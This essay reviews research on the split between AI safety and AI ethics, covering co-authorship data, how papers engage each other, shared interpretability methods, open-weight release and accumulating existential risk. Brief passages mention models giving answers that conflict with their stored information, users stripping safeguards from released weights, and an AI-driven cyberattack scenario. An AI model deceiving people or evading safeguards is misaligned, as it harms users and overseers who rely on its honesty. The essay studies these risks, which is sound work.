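Roytburg and Miller's study is the largest attempt to measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out the 6,442 that concerned safety or ethics. By keyword, 2,874 of these were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 were about both. They then mapped co-authorship among researchers with more than one paper.

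They found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were within one field. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, the figure would have been about half. Ties within the field made up 73.5% of safety authors' ties and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties. For every tie between the fields there were therefore about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, and

(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

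The three percentages are consistent only if every counted tie links two authors who are each classed as either safety or ethics. But 51% of authors in the network were mixed, meaning their papers used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller seem to have excluded these authors or assigned each to one field, so the figure probably makes the fields look more separate than they are.

Roytburg and Miller also report in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but in their detailed results this finding is about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors are on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost any group of scientists depends on a few very prolific people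 for its connections, so the result has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

A better sign of separation is the share of pairs of researchers from different fields who are linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships. This share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled.

Researchers in the two fields seldom write papers together, but this is not evidence that the fields compete for money. Heart surgeons and cancer researchers seldom write papers together either, and whether they compete depends on whether they share a funder. Fields with separate funders may compete less. If the Ford Foundation supports one group and Coefficient the other, neither can take the other's grant.

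Publication records could provide a better test. Following individual researchers would show whether people who worked on fairness before 2023 switched to catastrophic risk, and whether new students replaced them. One could also check which grant proposals in one field a funder rejected in the years when it expanded the other. Roytburg and Miller did neither, and their count of papers alone does not show who funded the work.

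Researchers say they are short of time and money. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants, such as experiments on emotional reliance on chatbots. The main obstacles were time, funding and access to participants. Technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines than others did. Bo and colleagues asked about research methods rather than existential risk, so the survey doesn't show that extinction research caused the shortages.

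### Mostly they ignore each other

In academic papers, the two fields ignore each other far more often than they fight. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and had an AI model, GPT-6 Luna, score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They sorted the papers into four groups:

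| Way of engaging | What it means | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leaving the other field's positions aside | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Acknowledging the other field but working separately | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Working on shared problems while being open about disagreements | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other field | 32 |

Radical confrontation appears in less than 1% of the papers, so the newspapers have given a misleading picture of what researchers spend their time on. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%). That difference fits the distraction argument, which is one side's complaint about the other.

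Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but their scoring can't detect a refusal. A paper on errors in facial recognition may leave out superintelligence simply because it is outside the paper's topic. The classification is also somewhat subjective. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final check was not independent.

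They left funding out of the study, although they suspect it may be a main cause of the hostility. They ask whether some sources of money encourage confrontation rather than cooperation. This would be worth testing by comparing papers with different funders.

### Research that serves both aims

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study interpretability, testing of AI systems, and rules for holding developers accountable. Interpretability is the clearest example of how one piece of research could serve both.

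Imagine that an employer uses a language model to shortlist job applicants. Researchers submit 1,000 applications twice, changing only the names. The model shortlists 300 people with names common among white Americans and 240 with names common among Black Americans. The researchers then search the model's internal activity for a pattern that appears mainly with the second set of names. They switch it off and run the test again, and the model now shortlists 290 people from the second set. The pattern accounted for

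(290 − 240) ÷ (300 − 240) ≈ 83%

of the gap, so the developer knows what to fix.

A safety researcher can use the same steps to study deception. She looks for a pattern that appears when a model gives answers that conflict with its stored information, switches that pattern off and checks whether those answers stop. Roytburg and Miller recommend that ethics researchers borrow interpretability tools from safety research to audit models for bias.

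Both researchers could also make the same mistake. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that a probe meant to detect whether a sentence is true might instead detect words like "not". The pattern in the hiring model might similarly respond to any unusual name. A better way to check such tools would help both fields, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider shared standards of evidence the largest opportunity for cooperation.

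Still, shared tools remove only part of the trade-off. A grant to develop the method helps research on both kinds of harm, but testing a hiring system requires its own staff, data and access. A donor who cares only about catastrophic risk could fund the method and the deception study but not the hiring audit.

Testing and accountability measures could also address both kinds of harm. Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that a model would pass only if it resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and treated different groups fairly. A law requiring independent audits could create a profession able to check for both bias and dangerous capabilities, though someone would still have to decide which checks come first.

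The two sets of priorities conflict directly on some questions, such as whether developers should release a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) so that anybody can run and modify it. People worried about the power of large companies often favour release because it lets universities and small firms use the technology without depending on a corporation's goodwill. People worried about biological weapons often oppose it because users can remove the safeguards, and a developer can't recall the weights once a terrorist has downloaded them. More money wouldn't settle this, since a model's weights are either public or not. Staged release, which gives outsiders access gradually, is a compromise, but the company still decides who gets access.

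### Can present harms add up to an existential one?

Kasirzadeh argues that present harms can accumulate into an existential catastrophe. If she is right, much of the supposed trade-off disappears. She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake images and tailored propaganda have ruined public debate, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information enough to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

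No superintelligence takes over in this scenario, so even a donor who cares only about humanity's survival would have a reason to fund research on misinformation or job loss.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread everywhere, but not that the world would fail to recover. It did recover, partly because scientists and manufacturers in many countries could work together on vaccines. Her trigger for collapse, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would also be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so it is not the "modest perturbation" that her theory describes.

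Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and recommends better monitoring and computer simulations. Until these exist, a funder can't tell whether $1 million spent on election misinformation reduces the risk of collapse by more or less than $1 million spent on controlling AI agents.

Swoboda and colleagues limit existential risk to human extinction, so they would not count a permanent collapse that left survivors. Kasirzadeh would.

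Her proposals for government include central control of the most advanced AI development, as with nuclear weapons, to prevent a sudden takeover. For accumulating harms, she wants a network of agencies that watch different parts of society and share warnings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. The two approaches are compatible but need different staff, so a government with a fixed budget would have to decide how many inspectors to assign to AI laboratories and how many to elections, labour markets and power grids.
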